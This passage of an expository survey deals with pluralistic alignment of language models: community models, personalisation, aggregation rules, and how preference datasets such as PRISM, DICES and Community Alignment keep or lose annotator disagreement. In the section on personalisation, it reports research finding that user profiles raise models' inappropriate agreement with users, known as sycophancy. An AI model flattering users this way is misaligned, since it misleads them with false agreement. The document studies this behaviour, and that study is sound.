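*Modular Pluralism* (2024) supports all three of Sorensen and colleagues' aims with one system. A main language model uses comments generated by several smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community. To present a range of views, the main model summarises all the comments. To adopt a stated perspective, it bases its answer on the comment that best fits that perspective. To match a population, it computes answer probabilities separately for each comment, then averages them, weighted by each community's share of the population.

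The default system had six community models, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. In tests of the first aim, it covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. When ChatGPT, as the main model, answered US survey questions as a member of a given group, it matched the group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with the community models and 53.1% without them. None of the six represents a religious community, so the grieving user would benefit little. Developers can, however, add a model without retraining the rest. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the need for community models by training a single small model to give several perspectives.

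Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe. A model trained on conservative news represents what those outlets publish, which may not be what a particular conservative reader thinks. Demographics are also an unreliable guide to individuals. Ryan and colleagues found that the largest model they tested predicted PRISM users' choices 54.4% of the time with no information about them, 53.9% with their demographics and 57.8% with examples of their past choices. Group models are therefore easier to defend when a user asks for a community's view than when the system assumes the user shares it.

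### Does personalisation reward flattery?

A reward model that learns what each user likes may also learn to favour whatever the user wants to hear, which is known as sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this behaviour. They counted only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, such as endorsing a false claim, because there is nothing wrong with agreeing when the user is right or respecting a genuine preference.

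They first examined whether annotators reward agreement. For three preference datasets, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Annotators don't seem to prefer flattery in general, although in some datasets they prefer it when the user needs correction.

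Personalisation had a clearer effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message increased such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different persona also increased it, so the models were responding partly to the social setting, not only to facts about the user. The personas were synthetic and the messages provocative, so the figure doesn't predict how often this happens in ordinary use. The experiment put profiles in the prompt and did not train reward models on individual users' choices. Such training could make the problem worse by rewarding the agreement directly.

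This is a good reason to limit what a model personalises. The grieving user's faith is a legitimate reason to write a religious reply. If the same user asks whether prayer can replace their heart medication, their faith may affect the tone but should not change the medical advice. A developer could use individual reward models for tone and values and a shared one for factual accuracy. But when a user chooses between two answers, the developer can't tell from that choice whether the user liked the tone or the claim.

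### Who should choose the rule?

By default, developers decide how to combine conflicting preferences, and those who use standard RLHF without considering the question have in effect chosen the Borda count. One argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they are responsible for the product, and a single rule makes its behaviour more predictable. But this arrangement gives a few companies control over how chatbots talk to people whose values their staff may not share.

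Letting users choose works best when an answer affects only the person who asked. It works badly when someone wants help harassing a neighbour, because the neighbour is affected by the answer but has no say in the settings. Sorensen and colleagues support customisation within limits, and suggest that developers may want to rule out steering a model towards hate speech. They also note that matching a population's distribution of views would reproduce harmful ones in proportion to their popularity. Some norms should therefore hold whatever a group prefers, but developers may mistake their own customs for such norms. A universal rule against inciting violence is much easier to justify than a universal rule about how to discuss modest dress. Users who never change a setting will also still depend on a default that somebody else chose.

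A public process could set both the limits and the default. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The voters fell into two opinion groups. The organisers favoured principles that had support in both groups, an approach closer to protecting the worst-off group than to majority rule. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles.

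OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in 2025, asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank answers to contested prompts. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement and revised some passages where participants disagreed with the document. Participants were consulted, but OpenAI decided which suggestions to adopt.

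Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record the dissenting judges' reasons. A developer could similarly publish the rule it adopted, the objections to it and each group's estimated regret. This would show the losing groups what they had lost and give them grounds to ask for a different rule, though it would not give them a vote.

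## How are datasets built so that disagreement survives?

Most methods for handling disagreement need information that ordinary preference data leave out. Soft labels require several judgements of the same item, jury learning requires a record of who made each judgement, and MaxMin-RLHF requires enough choices from each annotator to infer their group. Dataset builders decide whether to collect this information, often before anyone plans to train a pluralistic model on the data.

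*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how disagreement can disappear from a dataset. At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the answer, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. If five people gave an answer 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, they would keep only the 3 and the two 4s. The company supplying the annotators also removed people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped any pair of answers whose remaining ratings differed by more than 2 points. The published dataset leaves out about half of the annotations.

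Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Clearer guidelines probably explain part of this, but the last rise, from 0.71 to 0.79, came from filtering alone. Wang and colleagues filtered because they wanted consistent ratings, and a reward model trained on only about 10,000 pairs ranked first on the RewardBench benchmark. They acknowledged that some of the disagreement could reflect individual preferences.

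Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of disagreement in this dataset and later released its individual ratings, including the pairs that the original version left out. This was possible only because the dataset's creators still had the records. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still follows the older practice of keeping the three annotations that agree most and excluding samples with large disagreements, partly on the grounds that such tasks may be too subjective.

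### Six datasets that keep individual judgements

Other researchers set out to collect disagreement from the start. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had large panels judge the safety of chatbot conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bad answer. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators in 21 countries to judge offensive language. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, a collection of posts that people in five countries labelled as hateful or not. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains people's own conversations with chatbots. The table also includes Community Alignment and the version of HelpSteer2 with individual ratings.

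| Dataset | Task | Countries | Languages | Annotators | Items | Judgements per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Judge the safety of a conversation | US | English | 123 | 350 | 123 |
| DICES-990 | Judge the safety of a conversation | US, India | English | 173 | 990 | 60–70 |
| D3CODE | Rate how offensive a comment is | 21 | English | 4,309 | 4,554 | At least 24 |
| CREHate | Label a post as hateful or not | 5 | English | 1,061 | 1,580 | 25 |
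| PRISM | Rate answers in one's own conversation | 75 (by birth) | Almost all English | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations | 1 |
| Community Alignment | Choose the best of four answers | 5 | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| HelpSteer2, individual ratings | Rate two answers | US | English | About 1,000 | 12,000 pairs | 3–5 |

### Recording who gave each judgement

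A dataset needs at least an identifier for each annotator, which can be an arbitrary number. Researchers can then see whether the same people dissent across items. If the dataset also includes annotators' backgrounds, they can ask what the dissenters have in common.

Few datasets include enough background on their annotators to study culture. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that recorded annotators' demographics and some geographic information. Their search of major conferences produced 1,062 candidates, but they found only eight suitable datasets in total. Even in those eight, an annotator's "country" could mean their country of birth, current residence, longest residence or nationality. Saakyan and colleagues prefer birth or longest residence, because a recent migrant may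 not share the values of their new country and some online workers may report whichever nationality earns the highest pay. Lee and colleagues avoided much of this problem by recruiting nationals who lived in their own country and had spent most of their lives there.

Davani and colleagues recorded every annotator's values directly, using a 36-statement questionnaire about six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. Researchers can therefore group annotators by their values, regardless of where they live. The annotators filled in the questionnaire after labelling the comments, so the questions couldn't influence their labels.

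### How many judgements per item?

If 70% of a population finds a comment offensive, the share in a random panel of n people will typically differ from that figure by √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 26 percentage points for three people, 9 for 24 and 4 for 123.

Comparisons between groups depend on how many judgements each group provides per item. D3CODE's 24 judgements may include only three from each of eight regions. CREHate has five from each country and uses their majority vote as the country's label. If 70% of people in each of two countries consider a post hateful, a majority of five will call it hateful 84% of the time, so the two countries' labels will differ 27% of the time by chance alone. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly drawing random panels of five from all 25 annotators, and found that national panels agreed less than random ones did. They needed the individual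 votes to run this check.

Paying a large panel to judge each conversation leaves less money for other conversations. After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 careless annotators from DICES-350, the remaining 104 had supplied 36,400 overall judgements of 350 conversations. The same number of judgements would have covered more than 12,000 conversations at three each. DICES-350 suits research on how people vary, but it contains too few conversations to establish which subjects divide them. Researchers planning their own datasets can also draw small panels from the large one and measure how unreliable the small panels are.

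A safety expert and the majority of annotators disagreed about 34% of the DICES-350 conversations. Usually the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The full votes show whether that majority was 51% or 95%.

### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every group judges the same items. In a nested design, each group judges its own. Saakyan and colleagues use a simple statistical model that helps explain why this matters. The rating that annotator i gives item j is

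rating(i, j) = average + u(i) + v(j) + error

where u(i) is how high annotator i tends to rate and v(j) is how high item j tends to be rated.

Suppose that Brazilian annotators give Brazilian comments an average offensiveness of 2.4, while Indian annotators give Indian comments 1.8. The Brazilian annotators may be stricter, or the comments they judged may be more offensive. If both groups had judged the same comments, the offensiveness of the comments themselves, v(j), would contribute equally to both averages and cancel out, so the difference would come from the annotators.

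DICES-350 is fully crossed, meaning every annotator judged every item. D3CODE and CREHate are crossed by group, meaning every group judged every item. Each D3CODE annotator labelled only 40 comments, but every comment went to people in all eight regions.

In a crossed design, some groups may not understand the shared items. D3CODE used only English comments and admitted only people who said they read and wrote English well. Lee and colleagues collected 600 of CREHate's posts from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, and showed them to annotators in those countries and the United States. One post calls the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organisation. An American who labels it "not hateful" may never have heard of the party. A nested design avoids this problem and covers more local material. Dataset builders could combine the two designs by giving every group some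 shared items and some of its own, and using the shared items to estimate how strict each group is.

The choice of items also affects how much disagreement researchers find. Davani and colleagues chose half of D3CODE's comments from those likely to divide people, so the dataset can't show how often people disagree about comments in general.

### Personal judgement or a common standard?

Annotators can express different values only if their instructions allow it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own view, so the labels resemble answers to an opinion survey. Prescriptive instructions give them a standard to apply, such as a platform's hate speech policy. If they then disagree, someone has misapplied the standard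 or the standard is unclear.

Röttger and colleagues assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second applied detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement beyond chance was 0.20 for personal judgement, 0.78 for detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition.

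The short definition evidently did little to replace people's own views. Half of D3CODE's annotators saw a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, and everyone who labelled CREHate first read definitions and examples. If the Twitter result carries over to these datasets, many of those annotators still applied their own standards. Researchers could test this with D3CODE, because the other half of its annotators saw no definition.

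The second group agreed closely because its members applied somebody else's view of hate speech, not because they came to share one. A company enforcing a content policy needs annotators to do this, and written guidelines have the advantage that outsiders can read and challenge them. But whoever writes them settles the contested questions before any annotator sees an item. Röttger and colleagues argue that either approach can be right for a given purpose, and that choosing neither is worst because the labels then represent neither a range of opinion nor a consistent policy.

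PRISM and Community Alignment are descriptive datasets. Annotators for Community Alignment were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

A descriptive dataset needs a way to catch careless annotators without penalising unusual opinions. Davani and colleagues mixed in five plainly inoffensive comments and removed anyone who got any of them wrong. Community Alignment's checks offered four answers, only one of which fit the prompt. If the prompt requested a school science essay, for example, the other three answers might be a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. Removing people who often disagree with others, as HelpSteer2's suppliers did, can exclude sincere dissenters along with careless workers.

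### Ratings, comparisons and reasons

Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, which is partly why Kirk and colleagues chose ratings for PRISM. Researchers can turn ratings into comparisons, but not the reverse. Annotators used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and didn't see the score out of 100, so that earlier scores wouldn't anchor later ones. However, ratings take more thought and are harder to compare between people, because one person's 90 may be another's 70. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of feedback together.

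Written reasons can show whether an annotator liked an answer's tone or its claims, but they also depend on the instructions annotators receive. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons and written justifications to HelpSteer2, and used a language model to classify what the justifications mentioned. Factors close to the qualities that annotators had been rating appeared in 90.1% of them, while other matters of style appeared in only 5.9%. The paper attributes this to guidance that told annotators to focus on substance. If so, the justifications partly repeat the guidelines, and the same annotators might have given other reasons without that guidance.

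### PRISM's two stages

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023. In the first stage, 1,500 people answered a survey about their background and use of chatbots. In their own words, they described their values and how an AI model should behave, and they rated how important various qualities are in a model. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They differed much more over whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

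In the second stage, the researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something related to their values and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The annotator rated each answer, then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at every turn. Afterwards, the annotator explained what had been good or bad. The researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words, which should have reduced the disagreements over length that were common in HelpSteer2.

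This design captures what people want to talk about, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. It also lets researchers compare people's stated preferences with their behaviour. The qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model, although Kirk and colleagues note that the choice of models or the task design could explain this.

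But only one person rated each PRISM conversation. If a religious user gives a reply about prayer 90 and a secular user gives a reply about therapy 90, we don't know how either would have rated the other's reply. A reply that scored 20 might be one that everyone dislikes or one that half of people would love. Researchers can't use PRISM to measure agreement on an item or to calculate a soft label. In the formula above, they can't separate a conversation's v(j) from its one annotator's reaction to it.

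Developers can still use PRISM to learn individual tastes, because each person typically contributed about six conversations. They can also estimate average differences between groups, but only by assuming their statistical model accounts for differences in what the groups chose to discuss.

### Why similar answers hide preferences

Annotators can't choose an answer they never see, so Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, examined whether language models offer enough variety. Their survey of 15,000 people drew on 60 prompts, each with four replies. For most prompts, the replies were one from each end of an Inglehart-Welzel axis, a balanced one and the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. On the traditional to secular-rational axis, choosing a traditional reply scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1, and a person's position was the average of their scores. The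 survival to self-expression axis worked the same way, with 0 for survival and 1 for self-expression.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced reply. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant, and they matched only 41% of human preference scores. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

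Zhang and colleagues' 41% is the share of people whose scores on both axes were at least as high as the lowest model score on each. That includes everyone within or beyond the models' range of values, whether or not they liked the models' answers. The figure excludes every choice of the Llama default, because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values and would have given one side two of the four options. But Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choice. The survey is strong evidence that these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, answered alike, but weaker evidence that most people were unhappy with the result.

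Data collection can still miss disagreement when the answers are too similar. If all four replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" are secular, religious and secular annotators may choose the same one because it is warmer or shorter. The developer would then see agreement where there is a deep difference. The usual remedy is to draw more answers at random, but this is inefficient. When models wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets on average included a traditional answer. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a developer would need 23 answers per prompt for 60% of the sets to include one.

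Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" at once. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Averaged across models, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

To see whether this helps training, they paired opening prompts from PRISM with three different sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o played an annotator who always preferred answers expressing a particular value, and the researchers used its choices to adapt two Llama models by four methods. The table shows how often the larger model's answers beat the original model's when the goal was to express traditional values. A score of 50% means no change.

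| Method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Group relative policy optimization | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

The last method rewards answers that score above the average of several answers. Across both models, all four methods and all four values, negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases, though some gains were small. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in the prompt.

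GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results. That is reasonable for testing whether the candidate answers limit what a model can learn, because a model can learn a judge's preferences even when the judge is mistaken. But the experiment used no human preferences, so it can't show that the models learned what traditional people want. A model asked for diverse values may also write a caricature of a religious reply, which a religious annotator would reject.

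### What Community Alignment contains

The released dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who worked in two waves in 2025. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each conversation had two to four turns, and annotators chose the best of four answers at each turn. On the first turn, one was a default answer and the other three were negatively correlated, while on later turns all four were negatively correlated.

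The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which makes the data more useful for personalisation. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also use these prompts to test soft labels and distributional reward models. Annotators explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons. They had to write in English, even if the conversation was in Hindi, so that the supplier could check the explanations.

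The prompts that several annotators judge tend to leave out the subjects that may divide them most. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write these shared prompts and told it to avoid several subjects, including politics and emotional health. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss religion, politics and family. But only one person judged each of those conversations, as in PRISM. A message like the grieving user's is therefore more likely to appear in these conversations, which can't show how opinions differ.

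### Money and privacy

Xu and colleagues concede that preserving disagreement takes more money and computing power. PRISM paid its annotators £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, or roughly £15,750 in total. Having every conversation judged a second time would have cost more. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

Developers can save money by concentrating extra annotation on contested items. HelpSteer2 added two annotators when the first three disagreed strongly, and a developer could do the same but keep all five ratings. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models could help identify items likely to divide annotators from different cultures but couldn't reliably replace the annotators.

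Detailed records can also expose annotators. PRISM uses pseudonymous identifiers, but links them to people's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, marital status and country of birth, as well as their descriptions of their own values. It averages 20 people per country of birth, and because many come from Britain and the United States, other countries must have far fewer. Someone who knew a colleague had taken part might identify them from a few of these details, then read what they told a chatbot about abortion or their government. People who are unusual within their group are the easiest to identify, and averaging is also most likely to erase their views.

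Researchers can reduce the risk of annotators being identified by collecting less personal data. Aroyo and colleagues obtained consent and let annotators decline any demographic question. Davani and colleagues set no recruitment quotas for non-binary people, because recording their gender would be unsafe for them in many countries. Such precautions make small groups harder to study. Dataset makers could also publish age bands instead of ages, or give detailed profiles only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Soft labels need only vote counts, but modelling individuals requires linking each person's judgements, and a long enough list of someone's opinions may identify them even without a profile.

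## When is disagreement a difference of values, and when is it error?

A dataset that keeps every annotator's judgement also keeps their slips and guesses. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 100 people judged whether advances in electronics must come in waves if technological advances generally do. Of these, 82 said that the second statement follows from the first, 17 said that it might or might not, and one said that the two contradict each other. The 17 have a defensible reading, because "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The person who saw a contradiction probably made a mistake, but the counts alone can't establish that.

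### Variation as an end in itself

The usual argument for keeping disagreement is that it makes models better. But if majority labels produced a more accurate model, a developer with no other reason to keep the dissenting votes should drop them. Xu and colleagues offer a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. They call the preservation of variation a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. They argue that chatbots now give open-ended advice to huge numbers of people and can influence their political beliefs, so whose values the models express is a question about society that matters in its own right.

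They don't want to preserve errors. They count a label as an error if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface. Training and clearer guidelines can reduce these errors. They concede that separating errors from real differences remains hard, and that annotators' written reasons help but aren't enough to do it. They also distinguish disagreement from indifference. Five annotators who all call two answers equally good are indifferent between the answers, but they agree with each other.

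### Does the response express a preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that before developers decide how to combine or preserve annotators' responses, they should ask whether those responses express preferences at all.

The doubt comes from two older lines of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. He concluded that they had no attitude for the survey to measure and had answered anyway. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations stand out at that moment. They may choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale, or judge a treatment differently depending on whether they hear that 90% of patients survive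 or that 10% die.

Ghafouri and colleagues turn these ideas into four categories. The examples come from PRISM, and each shows one annotator's ratings of the same answer.

| Category | Example | Ratings | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms one on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
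| Measurement artefact: the process distorts the rating | The model merely repeats the user's question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, here not yet settled | The model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it, using pluralistic methods |

To tell the categories apart, they propose four tests of consistency. An annotator can rate the same item twice, rate two wordings of the same request, or compare the same two answers in the opposite order. Researchers can also check whether the annotator takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value. For repeated ratings on a 100-point scale, an annotator's score might be

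consistency = share of repeated items on which the two ratings differ by 15 points or less

Answers that change over time suggest non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator has no settled opinion. Sensitivity to wording suggests that the annotator is constructing a preference while answering, and sensitivity to order suggests that the annotator is taking shortcuts. None of these tests can detect annotators who interpret the question differently from one another if each keeps to the same interpretation.

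The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Xu and colleagues want to keep only legitimate variation, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend pluralistic methods for genuine preferences. They disagree mainly about doubtful cases, especially constructed preferences. There is a good argument for keeping many of these, because chatbot users also form their reactions on the spot. If an annotator finds a neutral answer balanced one day and evasive the next, users may do the same. But an effect of the annotation screen disappears when people use the chatbot, so developers learn little from a preference that depends on the screen.

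### How inconsistent are annotators?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person rated very similar material at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. An appendix gives a higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs. That larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, in which case many of the differences in ratings would reflect ordinary preferences between answers.

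For a stricter test, they kept only the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the same model gave the identical answer to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 25 non-attitudes concerned pleasantries or factual questions, and none of the four pairs on contested values was classified as a non-attitude.

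This result follows largely from how they classified the pairs. They reserved "non-attitude" for content on which they could see no plausible basis for a preference. Converse's respondents would hardly qualify, since he asked them about politics, where people can have reasons for a preference. The experiment therefore can't show how often annotators lack views on questions of value, which is the paper's main concern. For example, an annotator who rates a greeting carelessly may still have firm views on abortion.

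Some of the 44 pairs may come from the same occasion. At each turn after the first, PRISM's annotators saw two answers from one model, which could be identical. Several of the examples come from the middle of a conversation, which an annotator is unlikely to have had twice. An annotator who saw two identical answers may have moved the sliders apart just to choose one.

The PluriHarms test of wording is stronger. It used three pairs of prompts that one of the researchers judged equivalent. Annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Large gaps were rare (5%) for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but common (24%) for two requests to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. An engineer would see the same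 danger in both, but the second mentions maximising power output, which may sound innocent to a layperson. The annotator's ratings may therefore differ because of limited knowledge of reactors rather than unstable values.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed?

To study the effect on majority votes, Ghafouri and colleagues switched to another measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

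inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of their ratings

A value well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. A value near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the spread.

Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above the median. The researchers simulated panels of five and classified a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

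The 13-point difference is the gap between the two halves of the pool, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of filtering. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. An appendix counts 17 prompts with flipped verdicts when the panels came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines these counts, removing the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict on only about 11% of prompts. Removing a random half would also have flipped some borderline prompts, and the paper gives no such comparison.

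A bigger problem is that this measure uses no repeated ratings. One annotator might rate every prompt about self-harm near 90, while another gives 90 to requests for methods but 10 to questions about keeping someone safe. If the second annotator draws the same distinction in every theme, their inconsistency will be close to 1. The filter may then remove them, even if they would give the same ratings next week.

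### Could the filter remove a minority?

The filter in PluriHarms removed the more permissive half of the annotators. If their permissiveness reflects a considered view of harm, the filter changed the outcome of a dispute about values while appearing only to clean the data.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but they found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency among 97 annotators. The filter is therefore unlikely to target one demographic group. But demographics also predict individual judgements poorly, so a filter could leave the demographic mix intact and still remove most of the people who hold an unusual opinion. The researchers acknowledge that ratings which look incoherent may come from a value system they don't understand, and that strict thresholds can exclude valid data. They recommend reviewing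 cases by hand before excluding anyone, and leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

Their statistics give a reason not to exclude annotators entirely. In their model of the inconsistency scores, differences between annotators accounted for only about 11% of the variance, while differences between themes accounted for about half. Someone who rates economic harms erratically may be consistent about child safety, and removing that person discards both sets of ratings.

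As a gentler option, the paper also suggests multiplying each annotator's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score. This has the same bias in a milder form. If a strict group and a permissive group are the same size but have reliability scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the strict group's share of the influence rises from 50% to 60%.

### When the procedure creates the disagreement

Some variation has nothing to do with values. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to one of five screen designs for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five groups read the same definitions and labelled the same 3,000 tweets.

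| Screen design | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

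Annotators were assigned to screens at random, so differences in values are very unlikely to explain the gap between 26.8% and 33.5%. The lowest rates came from the single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators worked through a whole batch twice, once for each label, they applied each label less often if it came second, perhaps because they were tired.

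The screen also affected the models. Kern and colleagues trained a separate text classifier on each group's labels and compared the classifiers' predictions for new tweets. For offensive language, agreement beyond chance between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.68 to 0.90. The classifier trained on the single-screen labels differed most from the others. But each group used a different screen, so some of this variation may come from differences between the annotators.

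Working conditions can matter as well. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, but 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Agreement also fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Neither the length of a tweet nor the speed of labelling made much difference.

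The most likely explanation is that the students' attention slipped as coursework piled up, and that they spread the later batches over more days. The study can't separate the effects of delay and fatigue because they increased together. Near-perfect agreement doesn't prove quality either. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute may be comparing notes, although the procedure called for independent work.

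Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute only some of the disagreement to the annotation process. The students most often disagreed over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and both labels can be reasonable because Setswana political comment often criticises people indirectly. But this confusion also became more common in the later batches, so a split between negative and neutral can reflect either real ambiguity in the tweet or a tired annotator.

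### When annotators apply different standards

Annotators' written reasons can reveal differences that don't show in their ratings. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked native Arabic speakers from five countries to rate the cultural appropriateness of chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and to justify every rating. Three people rated each answer. The researchers then read the justifications for the 50 most contested answers, each of which received both a 1 and a 5, and found seven recurring causes of disagreement.

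| What annotators disagreed about | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take an Arab-Islamic position or stay neutral | Political answers that some found balanced and others too Western | – |
| Whether refusing is right or evasive | The model refused to write a post about the harms of the hijab | 5, 5, 1 |
| How closely to check religious law | An answer on polygamy implied a limit of two wives, not four | 1, 1, 5 |
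| Religious doctrine | Does God create evil? | 1, 5, 5 |
| Whether to judge a story by its form or its values | A woman splits her inheritance equally with her brother | 1, 1, 5 |
| Whether to apply a religious or a legal standard | Someone under the legal age asks how to get beer | 1, 1, 5 |
| How much staying on topic matters | A question about Qatar got an answer about Saudi Arabia | 1, 5, 5 |

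Altinisik and colleagues regard the disputes over neutrality, doctrine and fiction as legitimate pluralism. The polygamy case is different because two annotators caught a mistake that the third missed. An expert could settle it, but the average rating of 2.3 reflects neither the mistake nor any annotator's view. Some annotators were also much stricter than others overall, which provides little information about any particular answer.

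The researchers found that annotator error was rare, but they counted a rating as an error only if the annotator's own justification failed to support it. This test would miss someone who misread an answer and then explained the rating coherently. People can also write a sensible reason for a judgement they would reverse a week later. The annotator who gave the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 could probably have defended both scores. Researchers can learn from an annotator's reasons which standard they applied, but need repeated ratings to tell whether the annotator applies it consistently.

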